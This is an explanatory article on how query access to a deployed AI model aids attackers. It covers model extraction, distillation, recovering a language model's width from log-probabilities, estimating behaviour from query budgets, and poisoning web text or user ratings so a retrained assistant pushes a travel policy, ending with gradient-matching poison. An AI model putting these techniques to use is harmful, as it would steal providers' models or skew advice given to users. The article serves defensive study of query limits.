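# How Query Access to a Deployed AI Model Helps Attackers Target Training, and How to Limit It

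## How a public model can inform an attack on training

Someone who sends a deployed AI model enough inputs and records its answers can estimate what the model can do, where it is unsure and which kinds of answer it tends to give. Companies retrain their models, often on text from the open web and on ratings from users, so an attacker may be able to use these estimates to influence the next version. The attacker may instead use the recorded answers to train their own model.

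Query access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, without seeing its weights (the learned numbers inside it) or its training data. Anyone chatting with a public assistant has it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists six capabilities an attacker may have, including query access and control over training data. In NIST's chart of attacks on predictive systems (those that output a label or a number), attackers use query access to fool the model, increase its energy use or extract private information. The chart lists poisoning under control of training data or of the model. This section concerns attackers who have both query access and some influence over the training data, and the chart doesn't show what query access adds to that influence.

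### The loop in six steps

Suppose a company called Penhallow offers an assistant to anyone with an email address. Every four months, Penhallow retrains the assistant on new web text and user ratings. An insurer wants the assistant to recommend its travel policy.

1. Penhallow publishes the assistant. The insurer now has the same access as everybody else. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, legitimate use of a model's ordinary interface counts as a technique in its own right.

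2. The insurer queries it. How far this goes depends on the query budget, the number of queries that an attacker can afford or that the provider permits: at a tenth of a cent each, 100 dollars buys 100,000. It depends too on what comes back. Some services return log-probabilities along with the text. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 after "The capital of France is", the log-probability is about −0.02.

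3. From the answers the insurer forms an estimate of the assistant's behaviour: which policies it names, how consistently, and in reply to what sort of question. A spreadsheet may be enough. A more ambitious insurer builds a surrogate model, which is a model the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in for the target when designing an attack. Here it might be a small open model, trained until it recommends the same policies as Penhallow's.

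4. The insurer designs data or ratings. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes; a crop of web pages praising the policy would qualify. In targeted poisoning the attacker wants the change on chosen inputs only, so that the assistant pushes the policy on people who ask about skiing holidays and otherwise behaves as before. Ratings work through preference data, the ratings or comparisons of answers that a provider uses to train a model towards what raters prefer, as when a user sees two answers about insurance and clicks the better one. From a million such clicks Penhallow trains a reward model. That model scores new answers, say 3.4 for one and 2.1 for another, and its scores then guide the assistant's further training.

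5. The insurer gets the material into the training set. Web pages have to be online when Penhallow collects its text, and they have to survive its filters. Querying the assistant opens no door there. With ratings the position is different, because the account that asks the questions can usually rate the answers as well.

6. Penhallow releases the retrained assistant, and the insurer queries it again to see whether the recommendations have moved. MITRE lists this check as a separate technique and warns that it may be hard to detect, since a minimal number of queries can suffice.

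The last step is slow, and its results are hard to interpret. Penhallow retrains the model three times a year, so the insurer gets only three trials a year. Penhallow will also have changed much else between versions, so a shift in the recommendations may have another cause. To tell whether there was a shift at all, the insurer needs a record of the old answers. Queries made before the retraining therefore both help the insurer design the attack and provide a baseline for judging its effect.

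The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue lists every step in this chain with a maturity grade. MITRE grades model extraction and training data poisoning, which it defines to include tampering with feedback, as "realized". It gives the lower grade "demonstrated" to verifying an attack and to training a stand-in on a model's answers. MITRE grades each technique separately, so the grades do not establish that anyone has carried out every step against a single model.

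### Corrupting a model and copying it

People often use "attacks on training" to describe two quite different harms. In one, the insurer in the example corrupts Penhallow's own next model. The model then gives customers worse advice, and Penhallow takes the blame. The attack can succeed only if the insurer's material enters a training run that Penhallow controls.

A rival that wants an assistant as good as Penhallow's can skip all of this and use distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The rival might collect 200,000 of the assistant's answers and train a smaller model to produce the same ones. Distillation also has a legitimate use. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, describes its ordinary use as compressing a large network into a smaller one. Reasoning traces are especially useful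 for distillation. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, such as the lines of arithmetic before "the premium comes to 84 euros". The copying doesn't affect how well Penhallow's assistant works, but it puts the assistant's abilities into a product that someone else sells. Because the rival runs the training, it can check the result at any time.

Model extraction, the broader term, means building a copy of a model, or recovering some of its parameters, from its answers to queries. It covers both training the rival's student and working out only the numbers in one layer. Fidelity is how often a copy gives the same output as the original, whether or not that output is correct. If the rival's student matches the assistant on 90 questions in 100, including 8 that the assistant gets wrong, its fidelity is 90 per cent. A competitor selling a product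 would rather the student answered those 8 correctly, but someone who wants a surrogate on which to rehearse an attack may find the shared errors the most useful matches.

Both harms involve that surrogate. MITRE has separate entries for copying a model to steal it and copying it to prepare a further attack, but describes the querying in the same words in both. The attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its answers as labels to train a separate model offline. A provider that sees such traffic, as in a distillation campaign, can tell that someone may be copying its model, but not why. MITRE says these campaigns can run through resellers of access. Once the surrogate exists, the attacker can work on it in private, and the provider's logs won't record that work.

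### What the attacker can observe

NIST sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none beyond perhaps query access, and a gray-box attacker stands somewhere between, knowing for instance the architecture but not the weights. For planning limits on a public service, a finer division is more useful. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, built a risk-scoring method around a questionnaire that a system's owner fills in with one particular attacker in mind. Two of the questions concern feedback, and each has four possible answers:

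| What the attacker sees | Penhallow's case |
|---|---|
| Full access to the model's workings | An insider, or anyone at all if Penhallow published the weights |
| Scores | A developer whose interface returns log-probabilities |
| Decisions only | An ordinary user, who sees the finished answer |
| Nothing | Someone without an account |

The owner answers separately for what the attacker sees during training and what the attacker sees while the model serves users. An outsider like the insurer normally sees nothing of the training and has to work from the deployed model. The categories come from work on classifiers and fit a chat assistant a little awkwardly, since a 300-word answer reveals more than a yes or no.

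Shapira and colleagues then divide black-box poisoning into two kinds and map attacks to the conditions they require. In interactive poisoning, the attacker needs feedback from the target but can do without knowledge of how it works. In transferable poisoning, the attacker designs the data on a stand-in model and hopes that the effect carries over. This requires no feedback, but it does require some knowledge of the target's design or training, along with the training data or something like it. An attacker can therefore use queries in place of inside knowledge, or good public documentation in place of queries. When the attacker has to learn from the served model, the attack also depends on how often the owner retrains, because poison has no effect until the next training run.

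For each attack, Shapira and colleagues multiply ratings between 0 and 1 for the conditions it needs, rescale the product, and combine it with the success rates in published experiments and the damage the attack would do. A separate rule sets the risk to zero if a condition is missing entirely, so an attack that needs scores drops out if the system returns only decisions. By that rule, Penhallow could remove the attacks that need scores from its list by withholding log-probabilities, but those that need only decisions, or no feedback at all, would remain. The resulting figures deserve less trust than the list of conditions, because computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications behind the success rates, and a language model extracted the records, with an average accuracy score of 0.8 on the 50 that the researchers checked by hand.

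Withholding log-probabilities is one form of output perturbation, which means altering, rounding or withholding parts of an answer so that it reveals less. Reporting a probability of 0.8137 as 0.8 is another. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence or observe its effects and change their methods in response, are a problem for every such measure. If Penhallow caps each account at 500 questions a day, an adaptive attacker may open more accounts or ask fewer, better-chosen questions. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't adapt therefore shows little about how well it works.

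### Two spam filters

Research on the two halves of the loop developed separately, and both lines began with email. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) simulated a spammer who sends messages to a test account and notes which ones the filter blocks. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The spammer aimed to get one particular message through with as few altered words as possible, which was far easier than learning the whole filter. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a filter of this type, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast on large cases. Yet they also gave a procedure that always ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In their experiments, it came within 17 per cent of the minimum over half the time.

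Against the harder filter, the spammer needed a median of 261,000 queries when searching a dictionary of 23,000 words, and one run needed almost 6.5 million. Searching only the 1,000 most common words in the training mail cut the median to 25,000. A list of 1,000 random words did just as well, at 23,000, so the saving came from searching fewer words rather than from knowing the victim's mail. The shorter lists produced messages with 31 to 34 altered words, compared with 23 for the full dictionary. Against the easier filter, the random list needed about 9,000 queries. These medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a starting point, which made up 16 per cent of runs on one filter and 28 per cent on the other. Lowd and Meek had not designed their procedure to minimise queries, and they expected that a spammer who knew the field could manage with far fewer.

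All of this concerned a filter that did not change. Lowd and Meek ended with a question about one that its owner keeps retraining: "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?" The answer matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use queries against the next version of a model.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked the retraining itself. They assumed an organisation that retrains SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, about once a week on the mail it receives. Their attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Retraining on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, teaches the filter to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam. When such messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail, enough to make it useless. The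 1 per cent figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were so long that at 2 per cent they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together. A second version targeted one future email, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess 30 per cent of the words in the target changed its classification in 60 per cent of cases, though the test covered only 20 targets.

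Nobody in these experiments queried the filter. For the first, broad attack, the attacker needed to know only that the victim read English. Knowledge of the email helped in the second, targeted attack, but querying the filter would not have revealed it. The targeted attack was also harder to stop. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that measured how much each incoming message reduced the filter's accuracy. It caught every message in the broad attack but could not distinguish the targeted attack's messages from ordinary spam, because they damaged the filter's handling of mail that had not yet arrived.

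Nelson and colleagues call an attack exploratory if the attacker only observes a trained model's decisions, and causative if the attacker influences its training data. The 2005 spammer's attack was exploratory, and the 2008 spammer's was causative. A separate literature on copying models developed later. Researchers first extracted models from commercial prediction services in 2016, and in 2023 Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on stealing models and preventing it.

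### How much do the queries add?

An attack by someone with query access might have succeeded without it, as the 2008 attack on a spam filter did. People setting query limits therefore need to know how much the queries increase an attack's chance of success. If s(q) is the chance of success after q queries, the increase is s(q) − s(0), with the attacker's money, skill and access to the training data held constant. Most papers report only s(q), or a success rate for an attacker who knew more than queries could have revealed.

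It is particularly hard to tell from poisoning research how much querying a model helps an attacker. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers test the poison before they use it. A real outsider might get close to that knowledge by querying the model, find it in published documentation, or do without it. An attacker can also get a substitute for the training data without queries. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on an older kind of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows the training data, concedes that this is generally unrealistic, and suggests that a real attacker could use a substitute set drawn from the same distribution. For a model trained on web text,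 much of that substitute data can be downloaded.

Queries can also help an attacker a great deal. Without the assistant's answers, the rival has nothing to distil from Penhallow, although s(0) is still above zero because the rival could train on public data or another company's model. For the insurer, s(0) is what it would have achieved by publishing the same web pages without ever using the assistant.

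## Estimating what an attacker can learn, and from how many queries

To set a query limit, Penhallow needs to know what an attacker gains from the first thousand queries and from the next million. That depends on what each reply contains and what the attacker wants to learn. Three queries can be enough to recover every parameter of a very small model. About a thousand will show how often an assistant recommends a given travel policy. In 2024, researchers needed millions to find a single structural fact about a commercial language model.

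### What each kind of answer reveals

At minimum, a model returns a label, the name of the category it has chosen. Suppose Penhallow also runs a small classifier that marks insurance claims "pay" or "refer". Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10). An attacker who wants to know how close a claim came to the dividing line must keep altering it until the label changes, as the spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments did.

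A confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its label. If the model returns "pay, 0.924" for one claim and "pay, 0.622" for another, the decision is the same, but the attacker can immediately see that the second claim is closer to the decision boundary.

Log-probabilities give the same information about a language model's tokens. Suppose a user asks the assistant to choose between travel policies A and B and answer with one letter. A log-probability of −0.69 on "A" means the assistant picks A half the time. Someone who sees only the letters would need about a thousand queries to estimate that figure to within 3 percentage points.

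Each token of free text is in effect a label from a very large set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each can carry up to 16.6 bits, though the real figure is far lower because most words in a sentence are predictable. Text also contains information that scores don't, such as which policies the assistant names and what reasons it gives. A page of prose is therefore more useful than a few log-probabilities for copying an assistant's abilities, but less useful for measuring one probability precisely.

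A reasoning trace also shows the steps behind an answer. If the assistant replies only "84 euros", the insurer has to work out the pricing by changing the traveller's age, the destination and the length of the trip one at a time. If the reply includes the trace "base price 60, over 65, multiply by 1.4", the insurer can learn the rule from a single query. This works only if the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, which it may not.

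### Solving for a small model

With confidence scores, an attacker can sometimes recover a model exactly. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total t into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Suppose the claims classifier is a logistic regression with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. The attacker knows the type of model but not the weights or bias.

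The logistic function can be undone: if the model returns p, then t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Three queries are enough.

- At (0, 0) the model returns 0.622. Both weights drop out, so the bias is ln(0.622/0.378) = 0.50.
- At (1, 0) it returns 0.924, and ln(0.924/0.076) = 2.50. This is the first weight plus the bias, so the first weight is 2.
- At (0, 1) it returns 0.378, which gives −0.50. Subtracting the bias leaves −1 for the second weight.

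A model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, and an attacker can recover them with d + 1 queries. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them together, and the number needed is the same whether Penhallow trained the classifier on a thousand claims or a billion. If the service had returned only labels, the same three queries would have produced "pay, pay, refer", and infinitely many combinations of weights fit those labels.

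Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to attack models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. They extracted a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and one trained on census data with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, so the attacks cost about 7 and 15 cents. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

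BigML, a smaller service, offered decision trees, which sort each input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point, or leaf. A tree has no smooth function to invert, so Tramèr and colleagues relied on the fact that the score often differs from leaf to leaf. They used the score to recognise which leaf an input had reached, then varied one feature at a time to find where the path changed. They copied a credit-scoring tree with 1,150 queries and a tree built on a survey about steak with 4,013, again with complete agreement between copy and original. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank, which cut the number needed to copy a tree for tax data from 101,057 to 29,609.

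They then repeated the attacks on the logistic models and neural networks with the scores withheld, so the attacker had to train a copy on labels alone. In most cases, the attacker chose each new batch of queries near inputs where the current copy was least certain. The figures are averages over several datasets.

| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, complete agreement | 827 queries, over 99% agreement |
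| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, complete agreement | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% agreement |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 54,100 queries, complete agreement | 108,200 queries, 99.2% agreement |

Withholding scores multiplied the number of queries by 20 for the first kind of model and by 100 for the second. For the neural network, a fairer baseline is the 5,410 queries that gave over 99.9 per cent agreement when scores were available, which also gives a factor of 20. At Amazon's price, even 108,200 queries would have cost under 11 dollars. But these models were very small. One of the networks had 2,225 unknown parameters, while today's language models have billions.

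Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows that copying a model first can reduce the number of queries needed for a different attack. An earlier method could reconstruct a recognisable face from a face-recognition model with about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in the training set would take around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the model, then reconstructed the 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again. The results looked the same as those from the original. A provider watching for 800,000 queries would have seen about a twentieth of that number.

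### Finding the width of a language model

Nobody can solve for a whole language model this way, but an attacker can partly recover its last layer using a short algebraic argument.

Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's width, typically a few thousand. The output layer, a fixed table of weights, converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

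Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four cities. The score for Paris is the first hidden number and the score for Lyon is the second. London's score is their sum, and Rome's is twice the first minus the second. Three prompts might produce:

- hidden state (3, 1), scores (3, 1, 4, 5)
- hidden state (0, 2), scores (0, 2, 2, −2)
- hidden state (1, 1), scores (1, 1, 2, 1)

The third list of scores is one third of the sum of the other two. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two, because only two numbers enter the last layer. The rank of a stack of lists is the largest number of lists that can be chosen from it so that none is a mixture of the others. If W is the output layer and H holds the hidden states, the stack is the product WH, and its rank cannot exceed the width of the hidden states. An attacker who sees only the scores can therefore find the width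 by collecting lists until the rank stops rising. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because, for any one prompt, they differ from the logits by a constant, which disappears when the attacker subtracts one token's value from all the rest.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack on commercial models. Because computers round numbers, the rank of a real stack is never exact, but each additional direction contributes much less once the count passes the width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the method gave 757, and the paper showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

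The same calculation recovers the output layer up to an unknown mixing of its columns. An attacker can't determine the mixing from any set of answers, because different earlier layers could cancel it and produce the same answers.

In practice, no service returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias feature let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By raising the scores of four tokens at a time, Carlini and colleagues could see the log-probability of any token in the vocabulary. To find the model's width, they needed slightly more prompts than the width, and the log-probabilities of about as many tokens for each prompt, so the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the width. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models.

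| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find it | Cost | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

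OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show at most the log-probability of the token the model produced, and no longer offer logit bias. The change may have been less complete than that, since *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's interface as offering logit bias together with the log-probability of the most likely token. Anyone auditing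 a service should check what its interface returns.

An attacker can still recover the scores if the provider removes log-probabilities but keeps logit bias. Carlini and colleagues did this by varying the bias and watching which token ranked first, which took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, went further by exploiting rounding errors that occur when a computer adds the bias. From the tokens alone, they recovered the complete output layer of a small model, up to the same unknown mixing.

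Removing logit bias makes a bigger difference. Ellis and colleagues estimated the widths of 32 open models from single log-probabilities, by sampling until the same tokens had appeared under many different prompts. This took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, 12 to 190 times what the 2024 attack needed. The median was 4 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would cost 400,000 dollars at an assumed price of a dollar per million. The width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models. They also estimated the number of layers from how long the models took to respond to long inputs. This took only 10 million tokens, but the estimates were off by around 50 per cent even for the larger models, and they didn't test the method on commercial services.

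*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) may offer a much cheaper way to learn a model's size. It uses 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the exact year an organisation was founded. A model can't work out such facts from general knowledge, so it must have stored them to answer correctly, and the number of facts a model stores rises with the logarithm of its number of parameters. Its size can therefore be estimated by comparing its score with those of open models of known size. The method needs only the model's text output, so restricting access to log-probabilities would not affect it.

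Learning the output layer or the model's width would probably do little to help someone attack Penhallow's training. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" in learning the output layer. The width could help an attacker choose a surrogate of similar size, but the insurer does not need it to write web pages praising a travel policy. The interface changes of 2024 protected a trade secret but did little to hide how the model behaves, which is what the insurer most wants to know.

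### Measuring a tendency

To measure behaviour, the insurer can ask questions and count. Suppose the assistant recommends the insurer's policy in a fraction p of its answers to people asking about skiing holidays. Each answer counts as 1 if it names the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The average of n independent answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. Setting that distance equal to the error e that the insurer will accept, and solving for n, gives

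n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e².

For a rate near one half and an error of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25/0.0009, or about 1,070 queries. An error of 1 point takes about 9,600, because three times the precision requires nine times as many queries. The formula does not include the model's size, so a model with a trillion parameters is no harder to profile than one with a million.

Now suppose the insurer wants to map 50 topics, such as skiing, cruises and lost luggage. Measuring each to within 3 points takes 53,500 queries, which cost about $54 at a tenth of a cent each. Measuring each to within 1 point takes 480,000 queries and costs $480. If Penhallow capped accounts at 500 questions a day, a single account would need 107 days for the coarser map and 960 days for the finer one. The coarser map would just fit within the four months between retrainings, but the finer one would require more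 accounts.

The insurer may need more queries than these totals. With 50 separate estimates at 95 per cent confidence, two or three will probably be off by more than the stated error. To be 95 per cent sure that all 50 are within 3 points, the insurer needs about 3,000 queries per topic, or 150,000 in all. Detecting a change after retraining also takes more queries than measuring a rate once, because both measurements contain error. To estimate the difference between two versions to within 3 points, the insurer needs about 2,130 queries per topic on each version.

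Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If the assistant does something once in a thousand answers, an attacker needs about 3,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its frequency with any precision takes many more.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent and that the questions resemble those of real customers. Sending one sentence a thousand times measures only the assistant's response to that sentence, and if the service always gives the same reply to the same input, the last 999 replies add no information. The insurer therefore has to vary the wording, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well it guesses how customers write.

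If log-probabilities are available and a single token gives the answer, one query can replace the thousand, as with policies A and B. The insurer can also choose the most informative questions. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tests this idea for a benign purpose, measuring whether a language model treats groups of people fairly. It uses a small surrogate model to select the queries that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Surrogates with about 66 million and 110 million parameters reached similar levels of error, so the surrogate doesn't need to resemble the target internally as long as it roughly predicts the target's answers.

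### Choosing the questions well

At least for simple models, we can calculate precisely how much an attacker can reduce the number of queries by choosing them well. Suppose that Penhallow's classifier pays every claim below some threshold between 0 and 1,000 euros and refers the rest. The attacker wants to find the threshold to within 10 euros, or 1 per cent of the range. With claims of random size, the attacker needs on the order of 100 queries before one is likely to land that close. An attacker who chooses the amounts can start at 500 euros, move to 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval that contains the threshold. After seven queries, that interval is under 8 euros wide.

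*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general analysis. It treats an attacker querying a service as an active learner, meaning one that picks which examples to have labeled. For a linear boundary in d dimensions (a flat surface dividing one class from the other), reaching an error of e takes on the order of d/e queries if they are random, but only d log(1/e) if the attacker chooses them, under some assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

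With 100 features and an error of 1 per cent, an attacker needs about 10,000 random queries or 660 chosen ones, ignoring constant factors. For an error of 0.1 per cent, the figures are 100,000 and about 1,000. Each tenfold reduction in error multiplies the number of random queries by ten but adds only about 330 chosen queries. In their experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most linear classifiers using labels alone, with about 900 queries, which cost 9 cents at Amazon's price.

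The same reduction in queries may not carry over to a large neural network. Halving works because the boundary is flat and each answer rules out a large share of the remaining possibilities. A network's boundary can bend anywhere, so an answer in one region may imply almost nothing about another. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) constructs small networks whose output is zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which an attacker has to find before learning anything. It proves that if each feature can take p values, a network of width 3k can require on the order of p^k queries. For image pixels, which take 256 values, that is about 17 million queries when k = 3 and 4 billion when k = 4.

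Those networks are artificial, and a trained one is usually far more regular. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked neural networks in practice using only labels, choosing queries near the boundary worked little better than choosing them at random. Language models raise another difficulty because their inputs are tokens. An attacker can't move a sentence slightly towards a boundary the way they can change a claim from 500 euros to 505.

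Attackers can need far fewer queries if they start from a network that is already trained. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) copied image classifiers on services run by Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai. They reported needing about 3,000 queries for a network of some 200 million parameters, compared with 66,000 for an earlier attack on networks of that size. They saved queries partly by altering images to fall close to the decision boundary. But they also began with large public networks trained to recognise images, and retrained only the last layers for a narrow task such as telling traffic signs or flowers apart. Three thousand answers could not have determined 200 million parameters from scratch, but they were enough to adapt a network that was already mostly trained.

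In *INVERSENET*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021) assumed a service that returns only a label. Their method trains a rough copy on the first answers, then generates images that resemble the target's training data. These images make better queries than unrelated public pictures. The resulting copies matched their targets more closely than copies from earlier attacks did, both on three test models and on an Alibaba service that sorts images into "porn", "sexy" and "normal". Each answer from that service carries at most 1.6 bits, because there are only three labels. The attacker again made up for uninformative answers with public data and computing power, which don't appear in a provider's logs.

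A published query count depends on the attacker's resources as much as on the target. As good open models become easier to get, attackers should need fewer queries to make a copy of the same quality, even if the target and its interface stay the same.

### A correct copy and a faithful one

The number of queries needed also depends on whether the attacker wants a copy that gives correct answers or a high-fidelity copy, which repeats the original's mistakes too. Jagielski and colleagues measured both accuracy and fidelity.

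Their largest target was a classifier that had learned from 1 billion Instagram images and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The attacker sent it about 130,000 images to label, a tenth of the public ImageNet collection. On a lenient measure that allows five guesses per image, the better of two copies agreed with the target 86.4 per cent of the time. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels, with no queries, agreed 85.0 per cent of the time. This is one of the few experiments with figures for both s(q) and s(0), and the queries added only 1.4 points. When the attacker used all 1.3 million ImageNet images, querying raised agreement from 95.1 to 96.2 per cent. The gain is small because the attacker already had good labels for the same task, and someone with only unlabelled images would have depended on the target far more.

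Unlabelled data can replace many of the queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training on 4,000 of the target's answers gave a fidelity of 87.4 per cent. A technique that also learns from unlabelled images gave 88.8 per cent with only 250 answers. This experiment, by Jagielski and colleagues, favoured the attacker because the unlabelled images were the target's own training set.

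Perfect fidelity may be out of reach for any copy made by training. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing, giving the copy advantages such as the same data and random starting point as the original. Agreement peaked at 93.7 per cent. It was 93.4 per cent with different random settings, so the remaining disagreement came largely from chance variation in training. Agreement varies by dataset, and copies reached 97.6 per cent on photographs of house numbers. Unusual inputs are a greater concern for an attacker. On images altered to confuse the original, agreement fell to 67 per cent with different settings. An insurer that rehearses an attack on a surrogate could therefore find it least reliable on the unusual inputs the attack uses.

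An attacker can instead solve for the weights, as with the logistic regression. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, whose output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks the point where one internal unit switches on, and comparing the slopes on either side gives that unit's weights. This took about 12 queries per parameter, or 1.2 million for a network with 100,000 parameters, and the copy of that network disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 test images. The method required unrounded scores to 64-bit precision, however, and they could not extend it to deeper networks, where small errors in the first layer grow in each later one.

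For language models, the most direct comparison of query counts comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who ran six published attacks under matched conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. The target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the attacker saw only text. They measured accuracy on six standard tests. They measured fidelity with a text-similarity score, because two long answers almost never match word for word.

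With 1,000 queries, the attacks produced students with average accuracies between 55.8 and 61.1 per cent. The ranking by fidelity was quite different. Model Leeching, which keeps only the final answer from each reply, came within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy but had the lowest similarity score, 0.07. QEDKS, which trains on complete replies and sends follow-up queries, had the highest similarity score, 0.35, with an accuracy of 59.1 per cent.

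Liu and colleagues also ran four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries, and more queries did not reliably help. Accuracy stayed level for the simplest attack, which trains the student directly on the replies, rose slightly for another, and fell for the other two. The simplest attack also lost much of its fidelity at 10,000 queries. The student was already a capable assistant before the attack, so most of its accuracy probably did not come from the target, and the results do not show that 100 queries are enough to copy a 70-billion-parameter model. The lack of consistent improvement may reflect these training methods more than the amount of information in 10,000 answers.

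## Judging how far queries help someone plant training data

Once the insurer has measured how often Penhallow's assistant recommends its travel policy, it still has to change those recommendations through the next training run. Queries could help in three ways. The insurer could test its pages on a surrogate model built from the assistant's answers. It could look for topics where the assistant seems easy to shift. After Penhallow releases the retrained assistant, the insurer could repeat its questions to see whether the pages had any effect.

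The evidence for these uses is uneven. Surrogates help an attacker design poison, but researchers have often obtained them without querying the target. The best predictors of an easy target come from the training process, which an outsider can't see. An attacker can also plant a simple trigger without any queries. One team planted such a trigger in language models of very different sizes with 250 documents.

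### Poison that moves the weights in a chosen direction

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to mistake one particular photograph of an otter for a dog. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) did this by making small changes to photographs of dogs in the training set, which kept their correct labels. Training on the dogs taught the classifier the error, even though the otter photograph was not in the training set. This is harder to notice than adding the otter photograph with the label "dog", which anyone checking the labels would catch.

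The method exploits how networks learn. For each training example, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how the model's error on that example would change if the weight increased slightly. The program then moves the weights the opposite way, which reduces the error. Training on an otter image mislabelled as a dog would move the weights in a particular direction. If the altered dog images move them in the same direction, the classifier starts calling the otter a dog without having trained on the otter image.

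Let g be the gradient that the otter would produce with the label "dog", and h the sum of the gradients that the altered dogs produce with their correct label. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the dogs to make this quantity as small as possible:

B = 1 − (g · h)/(‖g‖ ‖h‖).

Here g · h is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

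Suppose a network has only two weights and g is (3, 4). Dog pictures with h = (4, 3) give a cosine of 24/25, so B is 0.04 and training on them also teaches the network the error. Dog pictures with h = (4, −3) give a cosine of 0, and a small training step on them barely changes the otter's classification. B depends only on the directions of g and h. Geiping and colleagues ignored length because gradients vary so much in size during training that no set of pictures could match them throughout.

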